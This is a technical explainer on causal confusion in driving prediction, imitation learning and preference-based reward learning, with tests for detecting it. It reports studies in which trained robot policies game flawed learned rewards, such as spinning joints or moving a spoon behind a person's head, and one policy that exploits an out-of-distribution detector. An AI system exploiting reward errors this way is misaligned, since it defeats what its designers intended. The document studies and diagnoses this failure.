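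The held-out encounters come from the same kind of drivers. When the driver went ahead in these encounters, the other car had again slowed early about 89 per cent of the time. A model that predicts 30 per cent will therefore look far too pessimistic, and only using it in a planner would show that it was right.

*Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction*, by researchers at Waymo and the University of Pennsylvania, reports about 10 per cent lower prediction error when the model is given another vehicle's recorded future path. Some of that gain may come from the predicted vehicle reacting to the other one, and some from what the other vehicle's future path reveals about the past, but the error figure can't separate the two.

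The same paper scores how strongly two vehicles interact by the mutual information between their future paths. Mutual information is the same in both directions, so when one car closely follows another, each car gets the same score for its effect on the other, although the follower does nearly all the reacting. This is no problem for finding interesting scenes in a large dataset, but a planner needs to know who affects whom, and the score measures only association.

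Tang and colleagues looked for the leak in Trajectron++, a network that predicts road users' paths. The network receives the ego plan by several routes. One of them feeds a summary of the whole plan into the part that decides which broad manoeuvres are likely, so the end of the plan can influence the prediction for the first second. They compared the full network, and a version with this route closed, against a network that receives no plan. Both reduced the average distance from the true path by 6.9 per cent. On a measure that scores predicted probabilities, the full network improved by 13.4 per cent and the closed version by 4.8 per cent. A benchmark based on probabilities would therefore have ranked the full network higher despite its leak. Tang and colleagues propose using a test based on Shapley values to exclude such networks before ranking the rest.

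They suggest two ways to build a better predictor. Engineers can feed the plan to the network one step at a time, so that the prediction for each moment depends only on the plan up to that moment. Or they can train a joint model of all the vehicles, run it forward, and overwrite the ego vehicle's movement at each step. Both methods follow the graph with the arrows removed. The Waymo researchers had considered step-by-step models but chosen a network that predicts whole paths at once, partly because step-by-step errors can accumulate and joint models of many vehicles take a lot of computing.

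### When seeing and doing coincide

Conditioning is not always wrong. In the two-box game, a player who can see where the prize is may condition or intervene and will get the same answer, because the choice of box then adds no information about the prize. As noted earlier, a forward model needs data in which nothing unrecorded influences both the action and the outcome. Two formulas show why. Let s be the state that the model receives, a the action, o the outcome and u everything else that was already settled before the action. Then

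p(o | s, a) = Σ p(o | s, a, u) × p(u | s, a)

p(o | s, do(a)) = Σ p(o | s, a, u) × p(u | s)

where both sums run over u. They agree if u makes no difference to the outcome once s and a are known, or if the recorded action carries no information about u beyond what s already gives. In the two-box game, u is the location of the prize, and both conditions fail.

The two-car example has a confounder even though the model knows the starting position and speed of both cars and the drivers have no hidden information. The planner conditions on a two-second plan, but the recorded driver chose the later part of that path after seeing how the other car had moved in the meantime. Those movements are the confounder, since they are not part of the starting state. Conditioning on both cars' states and the robot's next action gives the right answer for a single step, but conditioning on the whole plan at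 once does not.

Kaddour and colleagues describe the same fault in forward models of the kind used by MuZero, a game-playing program. Such a model predicts a later result from the first state and a list of actions, without the observations in between. Whoever produced the training data used those observations to choose the actions, so the model's predictions can be wrong for a planner that chooses differently. They report that this can be fixed by giving the model an extra variable that blocks the path from the missing observations to the action.

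Even without a confounder, poor coverage of the planner's actions causes errors. If no recorded driver ever accelerated at 5 m/s² towards a car with right of way, there is no data for estimating p(o | s, a), but a neural network will return a prediction anyway. In Madapathi's simulations, where actions were random and nothing hidden influenced them, one ordinary forward model had nearly twice the error on pairs of simultaneous actions that never occurred in training. Tang and colleagues therefore want a predictor to come with a detector for unfamiliar plans, so that the planner can't exploit unsupported predictions.

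### Reward models learned from preferences

A planner also needs a way to score the outcomes it predicts. When nobody can write the score down as a formula, engineers often learn it from comparisons: a person sees two recorded attempts at a task and says which is better. A reward model r is then fitted so that

P(B preferred to A) = exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

where r(A) is the total reward over attempt A. This model can suffer from causal confusion too, as Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*.

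Tien and colleagues studied three simulated robot tasks: reaching for a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. Each task had a known true reward, which they used to answer the comparisons, so human error did not affect the main experiment. To get attempts of varying quality, they took a skilled policy and replaced some, all or none of its actions with random ones. They trained each reward model on 52,326 comparisons, then trained a policy to maximise the learned reward. A reference policy trained on the true reward shows what was achievable. Each pair of figures below lists the policy trained on the learned reward first, then the reference policy.

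| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Learned reward | True reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10.0% / 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60.3% / 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1.3% / 97.0% |

The learned reward was higher for the bad policy than for the good one in all three tasks, which rules out the explanation that training failed to find a good policy.

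In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun because the model had learned to reward speed, which was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data. In the feeding task, nearly every recorded spoon approached the mouth from the front, so moving the spoon further towards the head almost always brought it closer to the mouth. The model rewarded this movement instead of closeness to the mouth, and the trained robot carried the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

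The feeding result also shows that deleting nuisance variables does not always help. Deleting them greatly improved the reaching policy, since joint speeds do not affect its true reward. It did not help with feeding, where the misleading input was the spoon's position relative to the mouth. That position is a true cause of the reward, but the model had learned the wrong function of it.

Missing inputs can be just as harmful. When Tien and colleagues removed information about the food from the inputs to the feeding robot's reward model, the robot's success rate fell from 97.3 to 4.0 per cent. It brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0 per cent of the time, even though it also lacked information about the food. So a reward model may need information that the policy can do without.

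More data helped some tasks more than others. Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate in feeding from 5.7 to 60.3 per cent, but in scratching only from 0 to 1.3 per cent. The fourth task was a running cheetah, whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed. The learned reward in that task roughly agreed with the true one with 7,140 or more comparisons. Simulated errors in the answers made the policies much worse, but test accuracy stayed high. Some reward models with 99.5 per cent validation accuracy led to worse policies than others with 98.5 per cent.

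*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this problem reward confusion and distinguishes it from a related problem that can occur without a learned reward. For example, in the video game CoinRun, the coin is always at the right-hand end during training, so agents can learn to run right rather than to get the coin.

### Why optimisation finds the errors

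A reward model that is right 97 per cent of the time can still mislead a planner. The planner picks the plan with the highest predicted value, and a plan can get a high prediction by being good or by being overestimated. Suppose 100 plans are all worth 0, and the model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 2.5 on average. With 1,000 such plans it will be about 3.2, but the chosen plan will still be worth 0.

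Errors from causal confusion are worse than random ones because they change consistently with some feature, so a planner can raise its predicted reward by changing that feature. Suppose a reward model wrongly adds 0.1 for each unit of joint speed. If speeds in the training data stay below 1, the error stays below 0.1 and barely affects the model's accuracy. But if the planner makes the robot spin a joint at 50 units, the model overestimates the reward by 5.

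Tien and colleagues measured this effect by comparing learned rewards with the true reward, using a scale on which 0 means that two rewards are equivalent. In the situations the networks had trained on, a large network's reward was closer to the true one than a small network's (0.210 against 0.233), but it was further away in the situations that policy training led to (0.707 against 0.598).

Tien and colleagues also tried two remedies. The first penalised the policy for straying from the training situations, as estimated by a separate network. The policy learned to exploit that network as well, and did worse. In the second, they compared ten attempts by the latest policy with each other and with the old ones, retrained the reward model and the policy, and repeated this 50 times. The policies still performed poorly. They describe this as a preliminary exploration, and the new comparisons covered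 whatever the policy happened to do. The result is therefore only weak evidence about queries chosen to separate one explanation of the preferences from another.

Conditional traffic models are also biased. A recorded driver who made a bold move usually had good reason to think it was safe, so the model overestimates how safe bold moves are. A planner rewarded for making progress will tend to select those moves.

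### How recent planners condition on their own plan

Most benchmarks would not detect the problem. According to *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), they typically score predictions made without considering the ego vehicle's plan.

Mustafa and colleagues warn that conditioning predictions on the ego vehicle's plan can make a planner too aggressive, because it implicitly expects others to yield. They attribute this to the assumption that the ego vehicle leads and everyone else follows. Their own predictor computes the others' positions at each step from the ego vehicle's positions up to the previous step, so later parts of the plan can't affect earlier reactions. Sampling several reactions to each plan also helps, because the estimated collision risk rises if the other car fails to yield in some of them.

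INTERACT gets the same benefit by overwriting the ego vehicle's tokens with the plan. This is an intervention, which is what the planner needs, although Distelzweig and colleagues call it "exact conditioning". Exact conditioning would also have to weight each simulated future by the probability that the model itself would have produced those ego tokens (the second product in the two-car formula), and overwriting leaves that weight out.

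INTERACT also limits how far the search can go. For each driving intent, it predicts how other drivers will react to one plan, then improves that plan while penalising distance from the original. Distelzweig and colleagues reason that other drivers respond to the intent, so a prediction stays valid when the plan changes slightly. The penalty should also make it harder for the search to exploit prediction errors. However, it measures distance from a plan built from the map, and recorded drivers may never have done anything like that plan in the same situation.

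Feeding in the plan step by step closes only one of the two leaks. Suppose drivers in the recordings often pulled out because the other driver had waved them through, but the dataset doesn't record the waves. A step-by-step model then learns that cars which have begun to pull out usually meet drivers who let them in. When the planner overwrites the ego vehicle's first movement with pulling out, the model treats that movement as evidence of a wave and predicts from the next step on that the other driver will let the car in. This is the same error as in the slot machine example, with the wave in place of the best arm. Changing the network's structure cannot remove this leak, because the data lacks the information needed to correct it.

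*SocialDreamer* (Sun, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a conversation planner that avoids part of the problem by representing the hidden causes explicitly. The planner uses language models to list possible hidden states of the other participants, such as what they know and want, and give each a probability. These probabilities stay the same for every remark it considers. After speaking, it updates them using only the others' replies, so its own choice of remark never counts as evidence, as the intervening formula requires.

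Sun and colleagues also argue that predictions learned from ordinary people still hold for a program that optimises its remarks only if the speaker's private reasons affect others solely through what they can see and hear, and the state includes everything else that matters. They add a threshold that rules out predicted futures in which the planner has a state of mind too improbable for an ordinary participant. The system scored 4.49 for achieving its goals on the SOTOPIA-Hard benchmark, against 3.44 for a language model answering directly. That comparison covers the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the treatment of actions contributed. The list of hidden states can also leave out the one that matters, just as a traffic dataset can leave out a wave.

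In *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) propose a conceptual design that states the causal assumptions behind each prediction about an untried action. They want those assumptions supported, where possible, by interactive simulation, controlled experiments or natural experiments. When the evidence is too weak to act on, the vehicle would wait or look again.

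## Testing a model for causal confusion

Engineers usually judge a trained model by its error on recordings they kept out of training. But those recordings contain the same misleading correlations as the training data, so a model can have a low error on them and still be causally confused, as in the brake-light car example.

A model's error can also barely change when its reliance on irrelevant inputs changes. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found this in *CADET*, an audit of the driving planner SparseDrive. They removed one road user at a time from the planner's input and measured how far the planned path moved. On average, road users that could physically affect the car had 9.5 times the influence of those that could not. In some frames, though, the most influential irrelevant road user moved the plan as much as a relevant one did. Removing the irrelevant road users changed the standard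 error measures by less than 0.1 m.

A model with high error on recordings has not learned the task, but low error combined with bad driving is harder to interpret. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) describes this pattern in driving systems trained by imitation and attributes it to causal confusion. However, small errors can also lead a policy without causal confusion into situations the expert never visited. Distinguishing the two causes requires tests that change what the model sees.

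### Test 1: remove a suspect input

The simplest test is to train two policies on the same demonstrations, one with the suspect input and one without it, and let both act. If the policy with the suspect input predicts the demonstrations at least as well as the other but performs worse when acting, that input is probably misleading it.

De Haan and colleagues ran this test on MountainCar, the one-legged robot Hopper, and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The suspect input was the expert's previous action. In MountainCar and Hopper, they added it to the short list of numbers the policy receives. The comparison policy got random noise in the same place, so a difference in network size could not explain the result. In the Atari games, they drew a symbol for the previous action on the screen, and the comparison policy saw the ordinary screen.

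All the policies reached almost zero error on held-out demonstrations. Policies that did not see the previous action approached the expert's score as the number of demonstrations grew, while those that saw it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the policy that saw the previous action had lower held-out error but scored lower in play. *AutoFocus-IL* (2025) uses the same design in the CARLA driving simulator, with icons along the top of each frame that depend on the expert's action.

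The outcome depends on both the training method and the input. De Haan and colleagues also tried generative adversarial imitation learning, which lets the policy act during training and compares its behaviour with the expert's. This method's learning curves were about the same with and without the previous action in the input, although it needed around 1,500 practice episodes on Hopper.

In those experiments the researchers planted the misleading input. Wang, Devin and colleagues (2019), in *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving*, found a similar effect with an input they had expected to be useful. They trained policies on 2.5 million frames from the video game Grand Theft Auto V, with the game's navigation system as the expert. Each policy received the view through the windscreen and an overhead drawing of nearby vehicles and pedestrians. Some versions of the drawing also showed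 the car's past path or a road map. The policies then drove ten times at each of eight new locations, and the game took over whenever a car was stuck for 30 seconds.

| Overhead drawing | Held-out error | Distance between interventions | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car facing up | 0.989 | 268.95 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |
| Car facing up, with history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 6.49 ± 5.72 |
| Car facing up, with map | 1.010 | 218.94 | 4.12 ± 4.42 |
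| North facing up | 0.969 | 235.85 | 2.46 ± 2.18 |
| North facing up, with history | 0.853 | 96.70 | 6.60 ± 6.32 |
| North facing up, with map | 0.975 | 213.79 | 3.46 ± 4.02 |

The held-out error, which Wang and colleagues call perplexity, is the average negative log-likelihood of the expert's actions, so lower is better. History lowered this error but made the driving much worse in both orientations. The collision counts vary a lot, but chance is a less likely explanation because the two orientations agree.

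The map rows show how Test 1 can give a false alarm. Adding a map also shortened the distance between interventions, even though a road map does not show what the expert just did. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that behaviour cloning tends to overfit the expert's data. That is plausible for the map, which slightly raised the held-out error, as ordinary overfitting would. It fits the history result less well, because adding history clearly improved the held-out predictions. Worse driving is therefore stronger evidence of causal confusion when the held-out error has fallen.

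Test 1 can also miss confusion when the suspect input contains information the policy needs. Wen's simulated walker received higher rewards with two observations than with one, even though the second led it to copy its past actions. An engineer who looked only at the rewards would have found no problem with the second observation. Chance can also affect the results, as it did with Codevilla's two random seeds. De Haan and colleagues averaged over five runs for each condition.

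### Test 2: make the cause and the correlate disagree

A second test checks a finished model without retraining it. The engineer stages situations in which the suspected cause and its correlate imply opposite actions. For the brake-light car, the engineer can wire the dashboard light to a switch and use a dummy pedestrian on a closed track, or simulate both. The light can be on or off and the pedestrian present or absent, which gives four situations. The shares below come from the 1,000 made-up frames used earlier.

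| Road | Light | Share of ordinary frames | "Brake for pedestrians" | "Brake when the light is on" | "Brake when both are present" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | On | 18% | Brakes | Brakes | Brakes |
| Pedestrian | Off | 2% | Brakes | Drives on | Drives on |
| Clear | On | 2% | Drives on | Brakes | Drives on |
| Clear | Off | 78% | Drives on | Drives on | Drives on |

The engineer needs to test both of the rare situations. A car following either wrong rule fails when a pedestrian is present and the light is off, so that test doesn't show which rule the car learned. Testing on a clear road with the light on separates the two wrong rules, but a car that needs both cues behaves correctly there, so this test alone would not reveal its error.

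Averages hide these failures because the rare situations carry little weight. The light rule is right in 96 per cent of ordinary frames and wrong every time in the two middle rows. Success rates for whole trips can hide failures in the same way. Suppose somebody steps into the road in 20 of 1,000 ordinary test drives. A car that never brakes for people will complete the other 980 and score 98 per cent. A car that always brakes for people but gets stuck at a junction in 30 drives will score 97 per cent and look worse. Engineers should therefore report a separate success rate for each row.

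Each row also needs enough trials. A car that fails one time in ten has a 4 per cent chance of passing 30 trials in a row (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04), so 30 clean trials make a failure rate of 10 per cent or more unlikely. They are little evidence against a failure rate of one in a thousand.

The other two rows act as controls. If the car ignores the dummy whether the light is on or off, the camera may not recognise the dummy as a person. If the car brakes for the dummy with the light on and hits it with the light off, the light is causing the difference. Xing's robot arm faced this kind of test when it had to do one task using the camera that had filmed the other.

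A car can pass the test and still rely on a cue that the grid leaves out. If every staged pedestrian stands at a zebra crossing and the clear roads have no crossings, a car that brakes for crossings will pass all four rows. Varying the location within each row would reveal this error.

### Test 3: change what should not matter

An engineer needs a specific suspicion to stage a situation that tests it. Without one, the engineer can change many parts of a scene that should make no difference and check whether the model reacts. The difficulty is deciding which parts those are. In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) used the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of recorded traffic, and had people judge which road users influenced the self-driving car that made each recording.

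Five people labelled each 20-second scene, marking every road user whose presence would change how a human driver behaved and including doubtful cases. The researchers counted a road user as causal if any of the five had marked it. Even so, only 13 per cent of road users on average were causal. The researchers then deleted the others and had several prediction models forecast the car's path again. Each model produces six possible paths, and its error is the average distance between the recorded path and the closest of the six.

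For a model called MultiPath++, the average error rose only from 0.376 to 0.395 m. This small rise was misleading, because the error went down in 43 per cent of the scenes and the changes partly cancelled out. Roelofs and colleagues therefore averaged the size of the change in each scene, ignoring its direction:

Abs(Δ) = average of |error after deletion − error before deletion|

For MultiPath++ this was 0.141 m, or 37.5 per cent of the original error. Across the six trained models, this share ranged from about 25 to 38 per cent.

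Deleting every non-causal road user changed the error by 0.131 m, averaged over the models, but not all of that change is causal confusion, because the deletion usually empties most of the scene. When the researchers deleted only as many non-causal road users as there were causal ones, the average change fell to 0.051 m, compared with 0.145 m for deleting the causal ones. The models were therefore less sensitive to non-causal road users than to causal ones, and much of the original change came from how many road users disappeared.

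Roelofs and colleagues suggest several explanations. Nearly empty scenes may be rare in the training data and therefore unfamiliar to the models. The models may also use other vehicles to work out where the road goes, even though they receive a map. After the deletions, some predicted paths turned right in the middle of a straight road. Relying on vehicles in this way is a form of causal confusion, since parked cars mark the road's edge without creating it. Overfitting also seems to contribute, since a model trained on a tenth of the data changed by 37.0 per cent, compared with 25.1 per cent for one trained on all of it.

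The labels can cause false alarms too. In a queue of five cars, the labellers were told to mark only the car directly in front of the self-driving car. But if the lead car brakes, the self-driving car will soon have to brake as well, and a good model may use that early sign. Deleting the lead car removes that information, and the test then counts the model's reaction as a fault.

Newer models do better on the same labels. Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026), in *Super Agents and Confounders*, tested two, MTR and EDA. Deleting non-causal road users changed the models' errors by 12.7 and 17.0 per cent, and deleting causal ones by 61.7 and 72.7 per cent. They also trained five copies of another model, QEANet, from different random seeds and identified which road users improved each copy's predictions. The copies agreed little more than they would by chance. In MTR, whether a non-causal road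 user helped or hurt was also close to random. A model can therefore look fairly selective on average while its use of particular road users depends on the random seed.

A model that ignores all road users would pass a test that deletes only irrelevant ones. This is a realistic risk. According to Jost and colleagues, the earlier study *You Mostly Walk Alone* found that randomly invented neighbours received almost the same importance scores as real ones. The engineer should therefore also delete road users that do matter and check that the predictions change.

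### Harder scenes, unfamiliar scenes and circular tests

In *ControlledShifts*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) turned the *Causal Agents* labels into a benchmark that shows how other differences between training and test scenes can look like causal confusion. They trained models on scenes with fewer irrelevant road users and tested them on the 15 per cent of scenes with the most, after removing those road users. The error in the final predicted position rose by 21 to 27 per cent for the four main models, and by 12 per cent for a very simple model given only the car's own past path.

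Removing other road users cannot affect a model that does not take them as input, so the simple model's error must have risen because the test scenes were different. Subtracting 12 from the other percentages would be wrong, since the simple model started with an error of 11.4 m and the best of the others with 2.4 m. Roelofs and colleagues made a cleaner comparison, using the same scene before and after the deletion. Navarro and colleagues also warn that a weak model may get only slightly worse because it had little accuracy to lose.

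Another way to rule out harder scenes as the cause of worse performance is to make the task easier. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested driving policies in simulation, randomly removing vehicles from 10,000 scenes. Driving should be easier with no other vehicles to hit or wait for. Yet when all the other vehicles were removed, the policies left the road more often and made less progress towards their goals. The drop in performance was smaller for policies trained on more data.

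Jeon and colleagues conclude that the policies rely partly on spurious cues from other vehicles, and suggest that this reflects a dataset in which other vehicles are nearly always present. The test cannot distinguish that reliance from a general difficulty with unfamiliar, empty scenes. Moving irrelevant vehicles to other harmless places, instead of deleting them, would keep the amount of traffic normal and give a clearer result. *CausalVAD* (2026) instead adds noise to a planner's internal features for vehicles or the map. This requires no edited scenes, but strong noise may produce features that no real scene would, and a planner can fail on those without being causally confused.

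Human labels are expensive, so the CADET audit used a formula to decide which road users were irrelevant. The formula gives a high score to road users that are in the car's path or on course to collide with the car, adjusted for their type and the detector's confidence. The audit flags any case where the planner relies heavily on a road user with a low score. The score does not depend on the training data, which helps when a misleading correlation holds everywhere in those data. However, a police officer directing traffic from the pavement would score close to zero, so the audit would wrongly flag a planner that relied heavily on the officer. The audit also misses cases where the planner reacts to a high-scoring road user for the wrong reason.

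Guo and colleagues also found that tests of this kind can be misleading. Suppose an engineer repairs a planner by hiding every road user with a low score, then tests the repair by deleting those same road users. The planner no longer receives them, so deleting them changes nothing and the repair looks perfect. One such repair got the maximum stability score of 1.00 on every planner they tried. They propose choosing the deletions another way, such as by using a simulated scene in which the designers have fixed what is relevant, or inserting new objects instead of deleting existing ones.

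### Test 4: check that later plans do not change earlier reactions

The last test is for models that predict how others will respond to the ego agent's plan. Another driver can react only to what the ego car has already done, so seconds three to six of a plan should not affect the prediction for the first two seconds. If they do, the model has the same error as in the example of two cars at a crossing.

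Tang and colleagues measure this with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. The team members here are three two-second segments of the ego car's six-second plan. The winnings are the improvement in the predictions for the first two seconds. Let v(S) be the improvement when the model receives the true segments in the set S and substitutes for the others. The substitutes come from a separate model that predicts the ego car's path. The Shapley value of segment i, where j and k are the other two, is

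φ(i) = ⅓ [v(i) − v(none)] + ⅙ [v(i, j) − v(j)] + ⅙ [v(i, k) − v(k)] + ⅓ [v(i, j, k) − v(j, k)]

This is the average improvement from adding segment i, taken over every order in which one could add the three. The averaging matters because neighbouring segments contain overlapping information. In a made-up case, the first segment alone improves the prediction by 6 cm, the second alone by 3 cm, and the two together by 7 cm. The third never adds anything. The second segment is therefore worth 3 cm if it comes before the first and only 1 cm if it comes after. Its Shapley value is

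φ(2) = ⅓ × 3 + ⅙ × 1 + ⅙ × 3 + ⅓ × 1 = 2 cm

The first segment gets 5 cm and the third gets 0, which adds up to the full 7 cm. The 2 cm for the second segment should have been zero.

Tang and colleagues applied the test to Trajectron++ on nuScenes, a public dataset of driving recordings. They compared the full network with the version described earlier, in which they had blocked the path that leaked information.

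| Segment of the ego plan | Distance error, full network | Distance error, route closed | Log-likelihood, full network | Log-likelihood, route closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 seconds | 0.0148 m | 0.0053 m | 0.0636 | 0.0119 |
| 2–4 seconds | 0.0049 m | 0.0000 m | 0.0192 | 0.0000 |
| 4–6 seconds | 0.0044 m | 0.0000 m | 0.0179 | 0.0001 |

In the full network, the two later segments account for 39 per cent of the total improvement in distance error and 37 per cent of the improvement in log-likelihood. With the route closed, their values are practically zero. The network's design guarantees this, so the near-zero result mainly confirms that the measurement works.

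The amounts are small, about half a centimetre for each later segment. But they are averages over ordinary traffic, and Tang and colleagues expect the bias to appear mainly in highly interactive situations, which are rare. The values also vary widely between scenes, with a standard deviation of 0.0444 m for the second segment, nine times its average. A benchmark based on this test should therefore report results for close interactions separately.

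False alarms can arise because the network's output is partly random, so the values for individual scenes are not exactly zero. Tang and colleagues suggest accepting a model if the values for the later segments stay below a small threshold. A true segment followed by a substitute may also contain a sudden jump that no car could make, which may cause the model to predict badly. The results also depend on which model supplies the substitutes, so Tang and colleagues propose using plausible paths from a motion planner instead.

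The threshold can miss some violations, because a later segment that makes the early predictions worse has a negative value and so passes. A more direct check would run the model with the same random seed on two plans that are identical for the first two seconds and different afterwards. Any difference between the predictions for those two seconds would reveal the leak, whether or not it improves accuracy.

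Neither version can detect a hidden confounder that acts from the first moment, such as the unrecorded wave. Tang and colleagues call temporal independence only a basic requirement, because a planner may also query the model about plans that no recorded driver carried out.

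## Listing rival explanations and choosing the most informative data

A failed test shows that a policy relies on the wrong thing, but not what the expert relied on. To find out, the engineer lists the explanations that fit the recordings and looks for situations where they predict different actions. The list can get very long, because each extra input doubles the number of possible explanations.

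### One network for every set of causes

Each input either causes the expert's action or does not, so n inputs allow 2ⁿ sets of causes. With 30 inputs, there are about a billion sets. That is too many to train a separate policy for each, so de Haan and colleagues trained a single network that can imitate the expert from any of these sets of inputs.

They describe each set by a mask G, a list of n zeros and ones with a one for every input the policy may use. The network f receives the inputs x multiplied by the mask, entry by entry, together with the mask itself:

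π_G(x) = f(x ⊙ G, G)

The network needs the mask as a separate input because a zero in the first part could mean either that the light is off or that the mask hides it. Training draws masks at random, with all 2ⁿ equally likely, and adjusts the network to reduce the average error

E_G[ℓ(f(x ⊙ G, G), a)]

where a is the expert's action. For continuous actions, ℓ is the squared error. For a choice among a few buttons, it is the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the expert's button. After training, the mask "light only" turns the network into a driver that ignores the road, and "pedestrian only" turns it into one that ignores the dashboard.

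Masking forces the network to learn rules that ordinary training might miss. When the mask hides the dashboard, the network has to predict braking from the road, even if the road and dashboard never conflict in the recorded frames. Training with masks but running the network with every input visible amounts to dropout, a standard technique that randomly hides inputs during training, and the policy can still use the dashboard light. In de Haan's experiments, dropout helped on some tasks, but choosing one mask generally worked better.

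To choose a mask without scoring all of them, de Haan and colleagues give each input a weight wᵢ and assume that a mask's score is a constant plus the weights of the inputs it includes. The probability of a mask then splits into separate factors, one for each input:

p(input i is a cause) = 1 / (1 + exp(−wᵢ/τ))

The constant τ sets how strongly the probabilities favour high scores. The program draws a mask from this distribution, scores it against new data, refits the weights to all the scores so far by linear regression, and repeats. At the end, it keeps the inputs with positive weights. With 30 inputs, it estimates 31 numbers instead of a billion.

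Suppose the four masks for the brake-light car score 0 with no inputs, 1 with the pedestrian only, 0 with the light only and 0.2 with both. Regression on these made-up scores gives

w(pedestrian) = ½ × [(1 − 0) + (0.2 − 0)] = 0.6

w(light) = ½ × [(0 − 0) + (0.2 − 1)] = −0.4

so the program keeps the pedestrian and drops the light. The shortcut can fail when the value of one input depends on which others are visible. If two inputs each score 1 alone but 0 together, and the empty mask also scores 0, both weights are zero. De Haan and colleagues defend the separate factors on the ground that the method returns a single mask in the end, which needs no correlations between inputs. That justifies the form of the answer, but it doesn't guarantee that the search finds the right one.

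A mask also records only which inputs a rule uses, so "brake when both are present" and "brake when either is present" have the same mask. A mask would not have fixed the feeding robot's reward model either, because the model used the right input but had learned the wrong function of it.

### Ensembles and diversified models

A common alternative is an ensemble, a set of networks trained separately on the same data from different random starting points, but all the networks may learn the same easy feature. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, tested this on pictures of birds in which every training image of a waterbird had a water background and every landbird had a land background. They then measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, where guessing would score 50 per cent.

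Choosing which data to label cannot reveal an explanation that is missing from the list. For example, an ensemble of two networks scored 34.8 per cent, and using extra labels to pick the better network raised this only to 36.0 per cent, because neither network had learned to recognise the birds reliably.

Lee and colleagues instead trained one network with two output layers, or heads. They trained both heads to label the training images correctly and to make statistically independent predictions on a second, unlabelled set of images. Training the heads to disagree would not have been enough, because a head that always gives the opposite answer to the other uses exactly the same features. They then used a few labels to select the better head, which scored 82.4 per cent.

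The unlabelled images have to include the combinations missing from the training data, such as waterbirds on land. For a driving policy, that means footage in which the pedestrian and the light do not match, though the expert's action need not be known. Masks work without such footage, but only if someone has already separated the inputs.

The number of heads matters too. Lee and colleagues tested this on an existing dataset in which each image combines four smaller pictures, each of which predicted the label perfectly in training. Going from two heads to four raised the best accuracy on house numbers from 66.5 to 75.1 per cent. On photographs of vehicles, it rose only from 51.5 to 53.4 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so even with four heads the model had barely learned one of the four explanations.

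Results were also modest on a naturally occurring shortcut. Many chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung show the drain used to treat it, so a network can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung. On patients without a drain, diversification raised the network's score from 0.717 to 0.737, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

People can sometimes choose between heads without any new labels. In one test, each image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle. A map of the regions that influenced each head showed that one used the digit and the other the vehicle. Anyone who knew that the vehicle determined the label could pick the right head from a single training image. But when a model imitates an expert, people are often unsure what the right answer depends on.

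### Separating the inputs into meaningful variables

Masks work only if each input carries one meaningful fact. A camera image consists of thousands of pixels, and hiding one pixel of the dashboard light leaves the rest of the light visible. Even a short list of numbers can cause trouble. Let p be 1 when a pedestrian is present and l be 1 when the light is on, and suppose the policy receives these two inputs instead:

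u = (p + l) / √2 and v = (p − l) / √2

No information has been lost, because p and l can be computed from u and v. But hiding u or v removes some information about both the pedestrian and the light, so no mask removes the light alone.

De Haan and colleagues used MountainCar to test how much this matters. The policy received the car's position, its velocity and the expert's previous action. In one version, they multiplied these three numbers by a fixed random rotation, which mixes them as in the example above. They then selected a mask using each of their two ways of collecting new data. Rewards closer to zero are better.

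| New data | Separate inputs | Rotated inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 30 episodes of running the candidate policies | −137 | −145 |
| 20 questions to the expert | −140 | −165 |

Rotation made both results worse, and the effect was three times as large with expert questions. The direction of the effect agrees with the algebra, but the sizes may not carry over to other tasks, because this task has only three inputs and the table includes no measure of variation between runs.

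For the Atari games, de Haan and colleagues used a β-VAE, a network that compresses each image into a small set of numbers and reconstructs the image from them. A training penalty encourages each number to describe a different aspect of the image. They used 30 numbers for Pong and Enduro and 50 for UpNDown, which they judged by eye to be the smallest sizes that still gave good reconstructions. They trained the network on random play as well as expert play so that the numbers would also represent unfamiliar states. Compression reduced reward somewhat even without a misleading input.

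They also checked what the selected mask meant in Pong. When they replaced the numbers it marked as nuisance variables with random values, the reconstructed images kept the ball and paddles but showed a different or unreadable digit for the previous action. Doing the same with a random mask of the same size also changed the ball and paddles. An engineer can run this check before asking the expert any questions, by changing one number at a time and seeing whether exactly one thing in the picture changes.

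### Measuring what an answer would tell

Once the rivals are on the list, the engineer can compare possible questions by how much each answer would narrow it. Entropy measures the uncertainty that remains. If rival G has probability p(G), the entropy is −Σ p(G) log₂ p(G), so two equally likely rivals have an entropy of 1 bit. Expected information gain is the present entropy minus the average entropy after the answer:

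gain(x) = H(G) − E_a[H(G | a, x)]

where x is the situation put to the expert and a is the expert's answer. Computing this directly requires updating every probability for every possible answer to every possible question. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, used an equivalent form that needs only the rivals' predictions:

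gain(x) = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

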